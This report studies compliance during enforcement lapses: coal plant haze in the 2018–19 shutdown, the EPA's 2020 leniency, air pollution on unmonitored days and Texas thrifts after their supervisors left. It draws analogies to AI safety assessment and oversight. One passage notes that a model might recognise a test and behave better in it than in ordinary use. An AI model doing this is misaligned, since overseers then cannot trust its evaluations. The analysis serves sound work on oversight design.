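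The percentages describe haze near the plants, not smokestack emissions. If a plant normally causes a fifth of the haze around it, 15 percent more haze means its own emissions rose by 75 percent. The researchers' popular account, *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown* (2025), describes the plants as producing 15 to 20 percent more particle pollution, which may be far too low. The average also can't show how many plants were responsible. Every plant might have polluted slightly more, or a minority might have polluted much more while the rest did not change.

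The comparison has some weaknesses. Haze did not differ significantly from its usual pattern on any single day before the furlough, but a joint test of all those days did find differences, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the length of the period. If the whole country had been unusually hazy in January 2019 for some other reason, the draft's method would have attributed that haze to the power plants. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a national event and found none, but a comparison with places far from any coal plant would have been a more direct test.

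### The pollutants that sensors kept measuring

Coal plants also emit sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Smokestack sensors measure both gases continuously and send the readings to the EPA automatically, and they kept doing so during the furlough. Enforcement of the particulate limits depends on inspections and manual sampling, both of which stopped.

| Pollutant | Measurement during the furlough | Estimated change | Approximate 95% range |
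|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate matter (haze near the plant) | no inspections or manual samples | +15% | +2% to +29% |
| Sulphur dioxide (at the smokestack) | continuous sensors | +3% | −5% to +11% |
| Nitrogen oxides (at the smokestack) | continuous sensors | +1% | −3% to +4% |

The estimates use the longer baseline, and the ranges come from the standard errors in the 2020 draft. Neither gas shows a significant increase, although the data are compatible with a modest rise in sulphur dioxide.

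Inspectors were absent for all three pollutants, but emissions clearly rose only for the one that was not being measured. The absence of inspectors alone therefore did not lead plants to emit noticeably more, at least where a machine was still recording emissions. Inspections and sampling stopped at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects.

The sensors may not be the only explanation, though. In an interview with the magazine Resources, Neha Khanna, one of the three researchers, mentioned that power companies trade emission permits for the two gases. A plant that emitted more sulphur dioxide in January 2019 would have needed more permits to cover it, a cost that did not depend on an inspector's visit.

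Local enforcement seems to have mattered too. Ruohao Zhang, who led the study, said in the same interview that the rise was concentrated in counties that met federal air-quality standards. Plants in counties that failed them hardly changed. Those counties often have stricter state and local rules, and state and local inspectors kept working during the shutdown. In the compliance formula, p (the perceived chance of detection) stayed higher for these plants because they had a second enforcer. Another possible explanation is that counties with dirty air have more haze from other sources, so the same increase from a power plant would be harder to see.

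### A device that costs money every day

A plant could emit more particles by burning cheaper, dirtier coal, running a less efficient generating unit, or turning down its pollution controls. Zhang and colleagues checked the first two indirectly. Different coals release different amounts of carbon dioxide for the same heat, but carbon dioxide emissions did not change once the researchers allowed for the weather and the heat from the fuel. The plants also did not generate less electricity from the same amount of fuel, as they would have if they had switched to less efficient units.

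That leaves the pollution controls. Most plants catch particles with an electrostatic precipitator, which uses static electricity to pull them out of the exhaust. It needs power to run, and an operator can turn it down or off without changing the separate devices that control the two gases.

Nobody observed an operator doing this. The researchers inferred it by ruling out other explanations, and called it "our best guess" (Wittenberg 2025, *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*). The guess is reasonable because a company could save electricity within a month but couldn't change its equipment or coal supplier that quickly.

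The draft includes a small model of the decision. In this report's notation, a plant chooses a level of daily effort x that minimises

V(x) × p × F + g(x)

where V(x) is the chance that the plant is in violation at that level of effort, p is the chance of an inspection, F is the fine and g(x) is the cost of the effort. More effort makes a violation less likely but costs more. The plant keeps adding effort until another dollar spent on it would save less than a dollar in expected fines. When p falls, it reaches that point sooner and makes less effort.

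A plant can cut its pollution control effort a little and still stay within the law on most days. The simpler formula, in which a company either complies or does not, leaves out these partial cuts.

The draft gives only an indirect figure for the daily saving. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide, cost an average of $2.15 per megawatt-hour to operate and maintain in 2017, or roughly $23,000 a day for an average coal plant. A precipitator's costs may be quite different. But the figure shows that plants had a financial reason to turn down their scrubbers too, and the sulphur dioxide readings suggest that they didn't. Plants seem to have turned down pollution controls to save money only where no instrument would record the result.

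The response is also evidence that habit was not the main reason for compliance, at least at the plants that cut back. Running a precipitator is highly routine work, so if operators had kept the devices on simply out of habit, a month without inspectors would have changed very little.

### How quickly the plants reacted

According to Wittenberg, the increase began within days of the furlough. The EPA's extra week of funding allows a rough check on whether plants were responding to the inspectors' absence or to the shutdown in general. Zhang and colleagues found no significant rise in haze between 22 and 28 December, when the government was partly closed but the EPA was still working. However, the figures for a single week are so noisy that an increase as large as the one that followed could have gone undetected.

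The draft doesn't show how quickly pollution fell after inspections resumed, although Zhang and colleagues write in the popular account that it dropped as soon as they did. In the draft, they tested the 57 days after the furlough as a single block. Average haze in that block was still above its expected level, by about a third of the furlough's increase on the longer baseline and about three-fifths on the shorter one. Neither excess is statistically significant, so the results are consistent with either a return to normal within days or a decline over several weeks.

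Either way, the plants could comply again without rebuilding anything. Average pollution also came down before inspectors could have visited all 204 plants, since fewer than 600 people covered industrial sites across the country. As general deterrence predicts, the plants were responding to the possibility of a visit.

Zhang and colleagues note that the EPA's enforcement staff had shrunk by more than 20 percent between 2007 and 2018, and that inspections had fallen by a third. Perhaps surprisingly, even this reduced enforcement was apparently still deterring some emissions before it was suspended.

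### The announced leniency of 2020

The second lapse began on 26 March 2020, when the EPA announced in a public memo that it did not expect to seek penalties when companies failed to carry out routine monitoring, testing and reporting, as long as it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. Six days earlier, according to the environmental news site Grist, the head of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, had asked President Trump to have the EPA waive such requirements. The policy was supposed to be temporary but had no end date until the summer, when the EPA, facing two lawsuits, said the policy would end on 31 August.

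The 2020 suspension differed from the furlough in the winter of 2018–19, when inspectors were absent but nobody had promised to waive penalties for violations they found later. In 2020 EPA staff were at work, and a spokesperson told Grist that the agency had opened more than 100 criminal and 460 civil cases between mid-March and the end of July. But the agency gave up the penalty, F, for violations it accepted as pandemic-related. This probably also lowered the chance of detection, p, because the agency relies heavily on companies' own reports to learn of problems.

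Joel Mintz, a law professor and former EPA enforcement lawyer, told Grist that companies and states took the policy to mean that the EPA was "basically suspending enforcement". Some states then relaxed their own enforcement. The Associated Press counted more than 3,000 waivers from state agencies, and Grist found that Pennsylvania's regulator did 37 percent fewer inspections after its mid-March shutdown. State and local inspectors, who may have restrained some power plants in 2018–19, were therefore less of a check this time.

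### Counties with many factories and counties with few

In a 2020 working paper, *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson of American University tried to measure the policy's effect on air quality. They counted the sites in each county listed in the Toxics Release Inventory, an EPA database of industrial and federal sites that release toxic chemicals. They then compared 650 counties that had six or more sites with 1,456 counties that had one to five. If the policy led factories to pollute more, the air should have worsened more in the counties with six or more sites.

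The pollution measurements came from the EPA's network of air monitors, not from the factories. Between 24 February and 25 April 2020, fine-particle pollution in the counties with many sites rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 12 percent, relative to the other counties. A later presentation by Persico and Johnson, *The Effects of Increased Pollution on COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (July 2020), gave increases of 13 percent for fine particles, 15 percent for coarser ones and 5 percent for ozone. The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), puts the fine-particle increase at 11.8 percent.

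The pollution estimates are fairly stable, but the health estimates are not. In July the researchers linked the extra pollution to 39 percent more COVID-19 cases and 19 percent more deaths. In the published version, they linked it to 53 percent more cases and 10.6 percent more deaths. The epidemic was changing daily in the spring of 2020, which complicates any estimate from that period, but the question of compliance depends only on the pollution figures.

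The pandemic complicates those results too, because lockdowns took cars off the road and the two groups of counties differed in population. Counties with many sites had an average of 359,000 residents, against 47,000 in the others. Persico and Johnson controlled for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, using mobile phone location data. If lockdown still cleaned the air more in populous counties, the true effect of the policy would be larger than 12 percent.

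Other biases could have the opposite effect. The pollution equation in Persico and Johnson's working paper has no term for the weather or for changes that affected all counties after 26 March, so only the measures of lockdown and travel can account for them. The estimate might therefore include an ordinary springtime change in air quality. A later check reduces this concern. According to Grist, the researchers ran the same comparison for 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found no major difference between the groups.

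### Missing workers or missing fines

A journal rejected the first version of the study because its reviewers saw another explanation. Factories might have polluted more because the people who ran their pollution controls were ill, in which case the air would have worsened even under the strictest EPA enforcement. Industry was making a similar argument at the time.

Persico responded by excluding every county that had reported a COVID-19 case before 26 March, and the increase in pollution remained about the same. This makes widespread illness among workers a less likely cause but does not rule out staff shortages. Tests were scarce that March, so a county with no reported cases might still have had some. A factory could also have lost workers to school closures or distancing rules without anyone being ill.

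It is hard to separate the effect of suspended enforcement from the effect of the pandemic, partly because the policy excused violations that the pandemic had caused. The companies with the best claim to leniency were therefore also the ones most likely to have real trouble complying. The 2018–19 furlough is clearer evidence because a federal budget dispute doesn't make it harder for a plant to run its pollution controls.

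Persico found one sign of opportunism. According to Grist, the counties where pollution rose had more facilities that the EPA had previously marked as high-priority violators. If illness had been the main cause, there would be no obvious reason for pollution to rise in counties with bad compliance records. But badly run factories may also cope worse with a staff shortage, so the pattern doesn't prove opportunism.

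The EPA rejected the finding. Its spokesperson told Grist that there was "no support" in the research for the claim that the policy had increased pollution. Andrew Wheeler, then head of the agency, told reporters that the policy "did not allow for any increase in emissions at all" (Reilly 2020, *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*). Kowalski's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases* reports that when a journalist later asked Wheeler about the study, he had not read it and described the changes as procedural.

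Wheeler was right that the legal limits stayed the same. However, Kowalski reports that the memo also suggested the EPA might not seek civil penalties from a company that exceeded its permit because of the pandemic. Persico gave Kowalski two reasons why emissions could rise even with the limits unchanged. Pollution control is expensive, so a company that no longer expects a penalty may find it cheaper to emit more. A company that doesn't intend to emit more might still take longer to notice and fix a fault if it has stopped its routine checks. She accepted that the agency might still be pursuing the worst offenders.

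The second mechanism, unlike deliberate cheating, doesn't require bad faith. A factory that stops testing its smokestack loses information that it needs as much as the regulator does. It first breaks the testing requirement, then exceeds its emissions limits by accident.

Persico and Johnson's estimate has little independent support. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, compared two pairs of Californian counties and found that fine-particle levels in counties with oil refineries did not fall below their ten-year average during lockdown. They suggest that refineries may have taken advantage of the policy. But they also cite research in which no US state had lower fine-particle levels than expected throughout the weeks after lockdown, so steady levels in refinery counties give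 little reason to suspect the refineries. With so few counties, local conditions could also explain the whole result.

### Fewer reports of pollution

Formal compliance fell more visibly. Grist found that companies carried out 40 percent fewer smokestack tests in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019. Over those two months, 325 facilities told the EPA they would be unable to submit their water-quality reports, while more than 16,500 simply didn't submit them. That was the fourth-highest level of non-compliance in 20 years, though three earlier periods without such a policy were worse.

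Reports of accidents fell as well. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports from companies and the public of oil spills, chemical leaks and similar releases. Sathananthan, an intern at SkyTruth, a nonprofit that tracks pollution, analysed about 260,000 of these reports from 2010 to 2021 in *EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting*. The analysis treats the policy as active from 13 March to 31 August 2020 and uses the average of the same months in 2019 and 2021 as the expected number of reports. There were 1,508 fewer reports than the expected 10,900, a shortfall of 14 percent.

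Sathananthan concludes that about 1,508 incidents went unreported, assuming that the real number of incidents was normal. The whole conclusion depends on that assumption, because fewer incidents with a larger share reported would produce the same number of reports.

| Change in incidents | Change in share reported | Change in reports |
|---|---|---|
| none | −14% | −14% |
| −14% | none | −14% |
| +10% | −22% | −14% |

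The first row is Sathananthan's interpretation. In the second, companies reported as faithfully as before but had fewer accidents because the economy slowed. In the third, pollution got worse even though the records showed an improvement. A regulator that judged the policy by the number of reports would see all three as good news.

About 45 percent of the reports in SkyTruth's analysis name no responsible company, and Sathananthan thinks most of these come from passers-by. If the whole shortfall had come from companies not reporting, that share should have risen to about 52 percent, but it stayed around 45 percent. This fits a general fall in incidents better than a failure by companies to report them. But people under lockdown also spend less time near rivers and pipelines, so passers-by may have reported fewer of the incidents that did occur. Since the public data don't identify who made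 each report, SkyTruth's figures can't show how much compliance fell.

### The shutdown of autumn 2025

The federal government shut down again on 1 October 2025, for longer than in 2018–19. The EPA listed civil enforcement inspections among the activities that would stop, and sent its first furlough notices on 9 October, according to Wittenberg. The shutdown should have been a chance to repeat the study of coal plants, but by early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a measured result. Khanna told Resources that she would expect similar behaviour if the incentives were similar, but stressed that this was a suspicion and the team had not analysed any data.

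Such a study would be harder than the first because enforcement was already weak when the shutdown began. Sellers and Barrett report in *Making America Polluted Again* that every type of EPA inspection they studied declined in 2025 compared with 2024. If a plant had already relaxed its compliance in the spring, it had less room to relax further in October, so a small change during the shutdown could mean either that plants kept complying or that they had stopped earlier.

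The full-year figures for 2025 also show the limits of continuous sensors. *Coal Pollution Spiked After Trump Administration's "Free Pass to Pollute"*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, reports that sulphur dioxide from coal plants rose by 18 percent. The sensors measure that gas, which had not clearly risen in the 2018–19 furlough. A company has less reason to care about even a perfect reading if it expects nobody to act on it.

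But the increase isn't a clean test of that idea. Reilly (2026) reported in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* that power companies burned more coal in 2025 and that most of the roughly 210 plants emitted more sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Emissions also rose almost twice as much at plants the president had exempted from certain rules as at the others. An exemption gives a plant permission, so it is closer to revoking a rule than to failing to enforce one.

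### Daily savings and the speed of decay

In the two earlier lapses, particulate pollution near coal plants rose within a 30-day furlough, and air quality in counties with many factories worsened within a month of the EPA's memo. Only the furlough offers evidence on recovery, because Persico and Johnson's first dataset ends four months before the policy did. The furlough is also the more convincing case, because it didn't coincide with a pandemic and the comparison with sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides used the same plants in the same weeks.

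Running costs can explain why the reaction was so fast. Suppose that a company saves c dollars for each day it suspends a safeguard, that stopping and restarting costs S, and that it expects the lapse to last T days. If it also expects to lose L through later fines or bad publicity, suspending the safeguard pays when

c × T > S + L

Suppose a plant could save $5,000 a day by turning down a device, but stopping and restarting it costs $10,000. Leaving L aside, the plant breaks even after two days, so whether the lapse lasts a week or a year makes little difference to its decision. A company that could save the same amount by dismissing a specialist team, but would need $600,000 to recruit and train a new one, gains only if the lapse lasts more than 120 days. It would therefore be sensible to keep the team during a shutdown that could end any day.

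A short lapse therefore tests safeguards that a company can switch off much more severely than it tests others. These safeguards can also recover quickly, because a plant can turn its pollution controls back up the day inspectors return. Compliance that depends on daily spending can stop and restart within days or weeks.

AI developers have safeguards of both kinds. Screening what users do with a released model takes computing power and reviewers every day, and a developer could scale it back overnight without laying anyone off. If an AI regulator disappeared for a month, this screening would be at greater risk than the team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

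## Air pollution on days without measurement

The suspensions of 2018–19 and 2020 were exceptional, but much shorter lapses in monitoring recurred all year at hundreds of American air monitors. Each monitor ran one day in every six, on dates that the EPA had published the year before. These lapses show whether people who keep the air cleaner on measured days also do so on the days between.

### A calendar for the whole country

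Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national limits for outdoor pollution and judges counties against them. Between 2001 and 2013, a county's three-year average for fine particles had to stay below 15 micrograms per cubic metre. A county that exceeds a limit goes into "nonattainment". Its factories then face more inspections and larger fines, and a company that adds capacity there must install the cleanest technology available, whatever it costs. The federal government can also block the county's highway funding.

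A traditional particle monitor draws air through a filter, which a technician has to collect and a laboratory has to weigh. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) cites 1993 EPA cost estimates of about $41,000 a year for a site sampling every day and $21,000 for one sampling every sixth day. To save money, the EPA let many sites sample intermittently on a shared national calendar, which it posted online. From 2001 to 2013, 42 percent of particle monitors ran one day in six, 33 percent one day in three and 22 percent every day.

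A factory manager or a county official could therefore look up in December which 60 or 61 days of the coming year would count.

### What the satellite recorded

The monitors recorded nothing on their off days, so Zou used data from a NASA satellite that passes over the United States at about 10:30 each morning. The satellite estimates haze in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres from how particles scatter and absorb sunlight. It measures the whole column of air, not just the part people breathe, but its measurements don't depend on the EPA's monitoring schedule.

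Haze near 1,193 sites monitored every sixth day was 1.6 percent higher on the average unmonitored day than on the monitored day. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. Pollution dipped on the day of measurement and returned to its usual level the next day, with no sign of a gradual decline in effort.

A gap of 1.6 percent is small, about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but it can matter near a legal limit. If a county's monitor averages 14.9 micrograms and the air is 1.6 percent dirtier on the other five days, the true average is about 15.1. The county is over the limit while its records show that it complies. (This treats haze and particles at ground level as moving together, which is only roughly true.)

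The day of the week can't explain the gap, because a six-day monitoring schedule falls on each day of the week once every 42 days. There is also no obvious reason for weather to follow a six-day cycle. When Zou adjusted for temperature, wind, rain, season and day of the week, the estimate barely changed.

Zou also looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to watch the calendar.

| Sites | Extra haze on unmonitored days | Approximate 95% range |
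|---|---|---|
| Monitored one day in six | 1.6% | 0.9% to 2.3% |
| Monitored one day in three | 0.3% | −0.1% to 0.7% |
| Monitored daily (same six-day calendar) | 0.2% | −1.3% to 1.8% |
| Six-day sites before they closed | 2.1% | 0.7% to 3.5% |
| The same sites after they closed | −0.1% | −1.3% to 1.1% |

The ranges come from Zou's standard errors. The results from the daily sites fit the theory, but their range is so wide that it includes the 1.6 percent found elsewhere. The closed sites are better evidence because Zou could compare each of 490 places before and after its monitor closed. The national calendar continued after a monitor closed, so Zou could check the same dates, and the gap had disappeared.

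The gap between monitored and unmonitored days disappeared after a site closed. Haze rose by about 2 percent on the days that would have been monitored, relative to similar sites that stayed open, and changed little on other days. Someone had therefore been reducing pollution on monitored days. If factories had only moved their most polluting work to unmonitored days, haze on those days should have fallen once the monitor was gone.

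### A newer test with different numbers

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), using data for 2014 to 2020, reports that pollution was about 9 percent higher on unmonitored days at sites that measured one day in three. Its result for sites that measured one day in six was inconclusive. Zou, by contrast, had found a clear gap at the six-day sites and, on average, none at the three-day sites, although he did detect a response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

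The two studies cover different years and measure pollution differently. The watchdog used a model that combines satellite and weather data with readings from ground monitors, so its estimate for a place might shift partly because the local monitor was off. Zou's raw satellite readings don't have this problem, which is a reason to be more cautious about the 9 percent figure.

A site-by-site check found significantly dirtier air on off-days at 151 of 423 intermittently monitored sites, but at only 22 of 609 sites monitored daily. Some other sites had cleaner air when the monitor was off. Of the sites with dirtier air on off-days, 18 percent went from meeting the standard to failing it once the evaluators allowed for the gap.

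In Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), Paul Bergstrand stressed that the evaluation had found no sign of malicious behaviour. The EPA nevertheless decided not to publish the 2025 calendar and agreed to keep later ones off its website. State and local agencies still receive the dates because they run the monitors. Only 193 of 956 fine-particle sites still ran intermittently in 2023, so the change affects fewer places than it once would have.

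### Who cuts back, and when

The gap depends heavily on how close a county is to violating the air-quality standard. In Zou's data, it exceeded 7 percent when the county's fine-particle level was above 15 micrograms per cubic meter in the previous month, and disappeared when the level was far below that. Pollution two or more months earlier made no detectable difference.

That timing suggests factories aren't acting alone, because they can't readily see last month's readings, whereas the local agencies that run the monitors can. A factory also has little motive to act by itself, since it would pay the whole cost of cutting its emissions for a day but share the benefit with every other polluter in the county. The coal plants in the 2018–19 shutdown had different incentives because federal inspectors check each plant's own emissions.

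Zou also found that the tenth of counties with the largest gaps stood out for wood-product manufacturing and mining, but not for power generation, although it emits more particles than any other sector. Zou's explanation is that power plants often run around the clock and can't cheaply change output for a day. Wood plants use only about 60 percent of their capacity, so they can postpone some production and catch up later.

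The timing of air-quality warnings suggests that officials also responded to the monitoring schedule. Many local governments issue "Action Day" warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy, and they have some discretion over when to do so. Across 346 cities and other areas, a warning was about 10 percent more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. The difference amounts to roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data.

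The chance of a warning was only about a tenth of a percentage point higher on monitored days, which is too small a difference to explain the gap in pollution. Even if each warning cut pollution by a tenth, the average effect would be near 0.01 percent. The warnings are still evidence that some officials considered the monitoring schedule, which makes it more plausible that they also privately asked local factories to pollute less on monitored days. Zou has no direct evidence of such requests. The practice also left residents less likely to be warned on unmonitored days that were just as smoggy.

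Individual companies may sometimes respond too. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received air readings from the state every five minutes and, according to a media report, used them to adjust its emissions to keep a nearby monitor's readings down. Oklahoma gave one of the company's plants similar access, then revoked it after hearing an allegation of the same kind.

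### Monitors that stop before bad air arrives

Even monitors scheduled to run every day miss some days. The EPA typically allows up to 25% of a monitor's required readings to be missing in each calendar quarter, and it leaves the missing days out of its calculations. The state and local agencies that run the monitors also forecast pollution, and their own counties face consequences if the readings are too high.

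Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether air pollution monitors stop when officials expect dirty air. They started from a case in September 2013, when officials deliberately closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge and caused days of traffic jams. A monitor on a firehouse in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days, which the EPA blamed on a malfunction. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, so the shutdown can't have been a reaction to the traffic.

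Mu and colleagues left that incident unresolved and studied the monitor's longer record. They used public pollution alerts as a sign of what officials expected. For each alert, they compared how often the monitor worked in the surrounding week with how often it worked 11 to 30 days before and after. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates instead of the alert dates, to see how large a difference chance would produce.

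The firehouse monitor normally delivered 88 percent of its readings. It delivered about 78 percent around the 21 alerts, and only about 60 percent on the day of an alert and the day before. Differences this large appeared in 1.4 percent of the random trials.

The same test on 1,359 monitors flagged 159 of them (11.7 percent). About 68 would be flagged by chance alone, so many of the 159 are probably false positives. Correcting for the number of tests leaves about 71 (5.2 percent). A few flagged carbon monoxide monitors may have been shutting down for the season. Still, the flagged monitors cluster in a way that chance wouldn't produce. In Phoenix, 23 of 86 monitors were flagged, compared with one of 29 in Chicago. Monitors in counties with a record of nonattainment were also more likely to be flagged.

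Readings can be missing for many innocent reasons, including power cuts, contaminated filters, staff shortages and routine maintenance. Bad weather might both break instruments and trap pollution, but Mu and colleagues could not predict missing days from weather data. EPA officials suggested to them that agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for periods of high pollution. This would explain why the drop starts before the alert. It is less convincing for Jersey City, where the monitor was most often off when high pollution was expected.

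Other data support the general pattern but don't establish the motive. A preliminary EPA analysis from 2022 found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitoring sites were offline more often on high-pollution days than on other days. The watchdog's evaluation found that air was about 4 percent dirtier when sites meant to run every day were off. A published calendar can't explain that difference, because these sites had no scheduled days off.

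In Zou's study, people seem to have polluted less on days when the monitor was running. Here, some agencies may have created the lapse themselves by not running monitors when they expected high pollution.

### The limits of habit

Sampling air one day in six dates back to 1972. Decades later, in counties at risk of breaking the pollution limit, the air was still cleaner on monitored days than on the other five. People there may have learned to follow the sampling schedule rather than to keep emissions low every day.

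The 1.6 percent gap reflects only the extra effort made on monitored days. Most of what kept pollution down on those days evidently worked on the others too. Filters, cleaner fuels and permits stay in place whatever the monitoring schedule, so their steady effect needn't come from habit. Dirtier air on unmonitored days also doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. The county's legal status depended on recorded readings, and Zou's satellite data can't show whether each factory complied with its own permit.

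Zou reports that haze around the monitoring sites fell by an average of 1.5 percent a year from 2001 to 2013, so the average gap between days with and without measurement was about as large as one year's improvement. Air quality improved over the long term while monitoring was intermittent, but the satellite trend can't show how much of that improvement the monitoring caused.

### Model releases as measured days

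Safety assessments at the release of an AI model resemble air monitoring on a known schedule. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large developer knows when its report is due because it chooses the launch date. It can put its best staff and most of its testing budget into the weeks before launch and cut back afterward. Unlike a county, which had to accept the EPA's dates, a developer can also delay a launch until the results look better. This gives it some of the control that local agencies had over their monitors.

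The comparison with air pollution is weakest for behaviour that training has fixed in the model. Air quality changes every day, but a released model stays the same until its developer alters it. If it refused to help testers build a weapon on launch day, it should usually refuse the same request a week later. Screening users and guarding against theft are more like a wood plant's daily output, because the developer can cut back on them after the assessment. A model might also recognise a test and behave better in it than in ordinary use, without the company intending it.

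The timing also differs. A monitor on a six-day schedule always came back on, and pollution fell again when it did. A release assessment might never be repeated for the same model, so effort could keep declining until the next launch. The assessment can also come too late to prevent an incident during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

Customers and independent researchers can examine a model on any day after its release, much as the satellite passed over whether or not the monitors were running. They have no such access to models that a company is still testing or uses only internally.

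## Savings banks in the US Southwest after their supervisors left

A satellite can record the haze near a power plant, but judging a bank's lending takes someone who can read the loan files and recognize a sound loan. AI regulators face a similar task when they decide whether a developer's safety tests were good enough. In September 1983, the regulator of savings banks in five southwestern states lost nearly all the staff who could make such judgments, and it took more than two years to recover. The savings banks remained under the same federal rules as those elsewhere in the country.

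Kandrac and Schlusche used this episode to measure what supervisors contribute beyond the rules they apply in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). Most of the figures below come from their fuller 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*.

### Loans that could not fall behind

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, lent households' deposits mainly as home mortgages. Around 1980 interest rates rose so far that many thrifts paid more for deposits than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. Congress tried to help by letting them into riskier and potentially more profitable business, such as loans for commercial property and construction. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the federal insurer of commercial banks, reports that by the end of 1982 the industry's tangible capital,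 roughly the owners' own money, had shrunk to 0.5 percent of its assets. An owner with so little left to lose keeps the profit if a gamble succeeds, while a government insurance fund repays most depositors if it fails.

Two groups of officials watched the thrifts. Examiners were federal employees who checked the accounts for breaches of specific rules. Until 1987 they had no authority to classify loans by how likely the borrower was to repay. Supervisors worked for the twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks. They visited thrifts, judged the quality of the loans and the managers, and pressed boards of directors to correct problems.

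The FDIC gives an example of a loan that needed such judgment. A developer wants to borrow $1 million for two years, and the thrift charges 12 percent interest and a $40,000 fee. The thrift lends $1.28 million and pays itself the interest and the fee out of the loan. It books the fee as income immediately, and the developer cannot miss an interest payment because the thrift is making the payments. The loan looks healthy for two years even if there is no demand for the building. Loan fees supplied nearly all the net income of the fastest-growing thrifts in 1983 and 1984.

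### Two field agents for almost 500 thrifts

The supervisory office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texans had wanted it in Dallas since the 1950s, and in 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, the national regulator, agreed. The official reason was better transport links. A government survey of the district's thrifts found that they neither clearly favoured nor opposed the move. The move was not a response to how thrifts in the region were lending, which matters for the research.

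The move happened within months, and the relocation packages were meagre. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including its chief. Nearly all of the remaining eleven were clerks or junior assistants. Only two were field agents, and they split almost 500 thrifts and 550,000 square miles between them, with the Red River as the boundary. The regional bank's president had warned that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market".

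Kandrac and Schlusche report that the examiners did not resign in such numbers, but the Governor's Task Force on the Savings and Loan Industry's *Report to the Honorable William P. Clements, Jr* (1988), written for the governor of Texas, says the district lost most of them. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent in the year after the move, while the national average held steady. Many of the remaining examinations lasted part of a day instead of several days, so that figure understates the decline. In 1984, 43 percent of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share. The White House budget office also ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983, which discouraged recruitment.

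Thrifts could hardly have missed their supervisors' departure, because they were the regional bank's member-owners and paid the fees for its supervision. Unlike a government shutdown or the EPA's 2020 policy, this lapse began without a decision to stop enforcement.

### What the thrifts did with the freedom

Kandrac and Schlusche compared the district's thrifts with those elsewhere, before and after the move. They included only federally chartered thrifts, which all faced the same capital requirements and lending limits, so differences between state laws should not distort the result. Their main measure was the share of a thrift's assets in three risky categories: commercial property loans, loans for buying and developing land, and investments in subsidiaries that could do business that the thrift itself could not. At the end of 1982, this share averaged 9.8 percent in the district and 7.3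 percent elsewhere.

In the year before the supervisors left, the risky share moved in parallel in the district and elsewhere. It then rose sharply in the district and stayed nearly flat elsewhere. The district's extra increase averaged between 3.3 and 5.0 percentage points over the reports from December 1983 to June 1985, depending on which local conditions the researchers adjusted for. The lowest estimate has a 95 percent range of about 1.7 to 4.8 points. By the end of 1985, the gap had passed 7 points.

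Suppose a thrift has $100 million in assets and $3.5 million in capital, about the average ratio under the regulator's lenient accounting in the mid-1980s. Putting an extra 7 percentage points of its assets into risky loans means $7 million more of them. If half of that amount proves worthless, the loss equals all of the thrift's capital.

The thrifts also grew. After the move, their assets were on average 15 to 21 percent larger than if they had grown like thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios, which anyone could check against a rule, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points. But the increase came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which the regulator accepted as capital although they could not absorb a real loss. Without those items, the ratio fell by about a point, leaving the thrifts with less protection against losses.

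Most of this was probably legal. Federal thrifts could put up to 40 percent of their assets into commercial property loans, and the average thrift was far below that. The supervisors had restrained lending even within the legal limits, by questioning particular loans and managers. The compliance formula does not describe this very well, because it assumes a clear breach and a fine. Frontier AI rules that tell a developer to reduce risks to an acceptable level leave a similar gap between what the text allows and what is sensible.

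All these figures come from the thrifts' own filings, and a thrift that nobody visited could more easily make its loans look safer than they were. If some did, risk rose more than the figures show. Later failures provided evidence that was harder to manipulate.

### Would Texas have boomed anyway?

Conditions in Texas already encouraged reckless property lending. Oil had made the state rich, a 1981 tax law favoured commercial building, and Texas had some of the most liberal thrift laws in the country. Texas thrifts' assets grew by 117 percent between 1982 and 1985, about twice the national rate. The boom could plausibly have driven growth at the district's thrifts even if every supervisor had stayed.

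Kandrac and Schlusche answered with narrower comparisons.

| Comparison | Extra rise in risky share after the move (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The district's thrifts and thrifts in all other districts | 3.3 to 5.0 |
| Arkansas thrifts and Missouri thrifts | 4.7 to 9.1 |
| Texas thrifts and thrifts in the rest of the district | no significant difference |
| Similar commercial banks inside and outside the district | close to zero |

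Arkansas and Missouri are neighbours of similar size, but only Arkansas was in the affected district. Although neither state depended much on oil, Arkansas thrifts took on more risk than Missouri thrifts. Texas thrifts did not stand out from the others in the district, and excluding them from the main calculation barely changed the result. Thrifts in the district also took on more risk than thrifts in five other oil-producing states.

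The commercial banks are perhaps the best check, because they had access to the same property boom but answered to different supervisors. If eager borrowers had caused the change, these banks should have lent more too.

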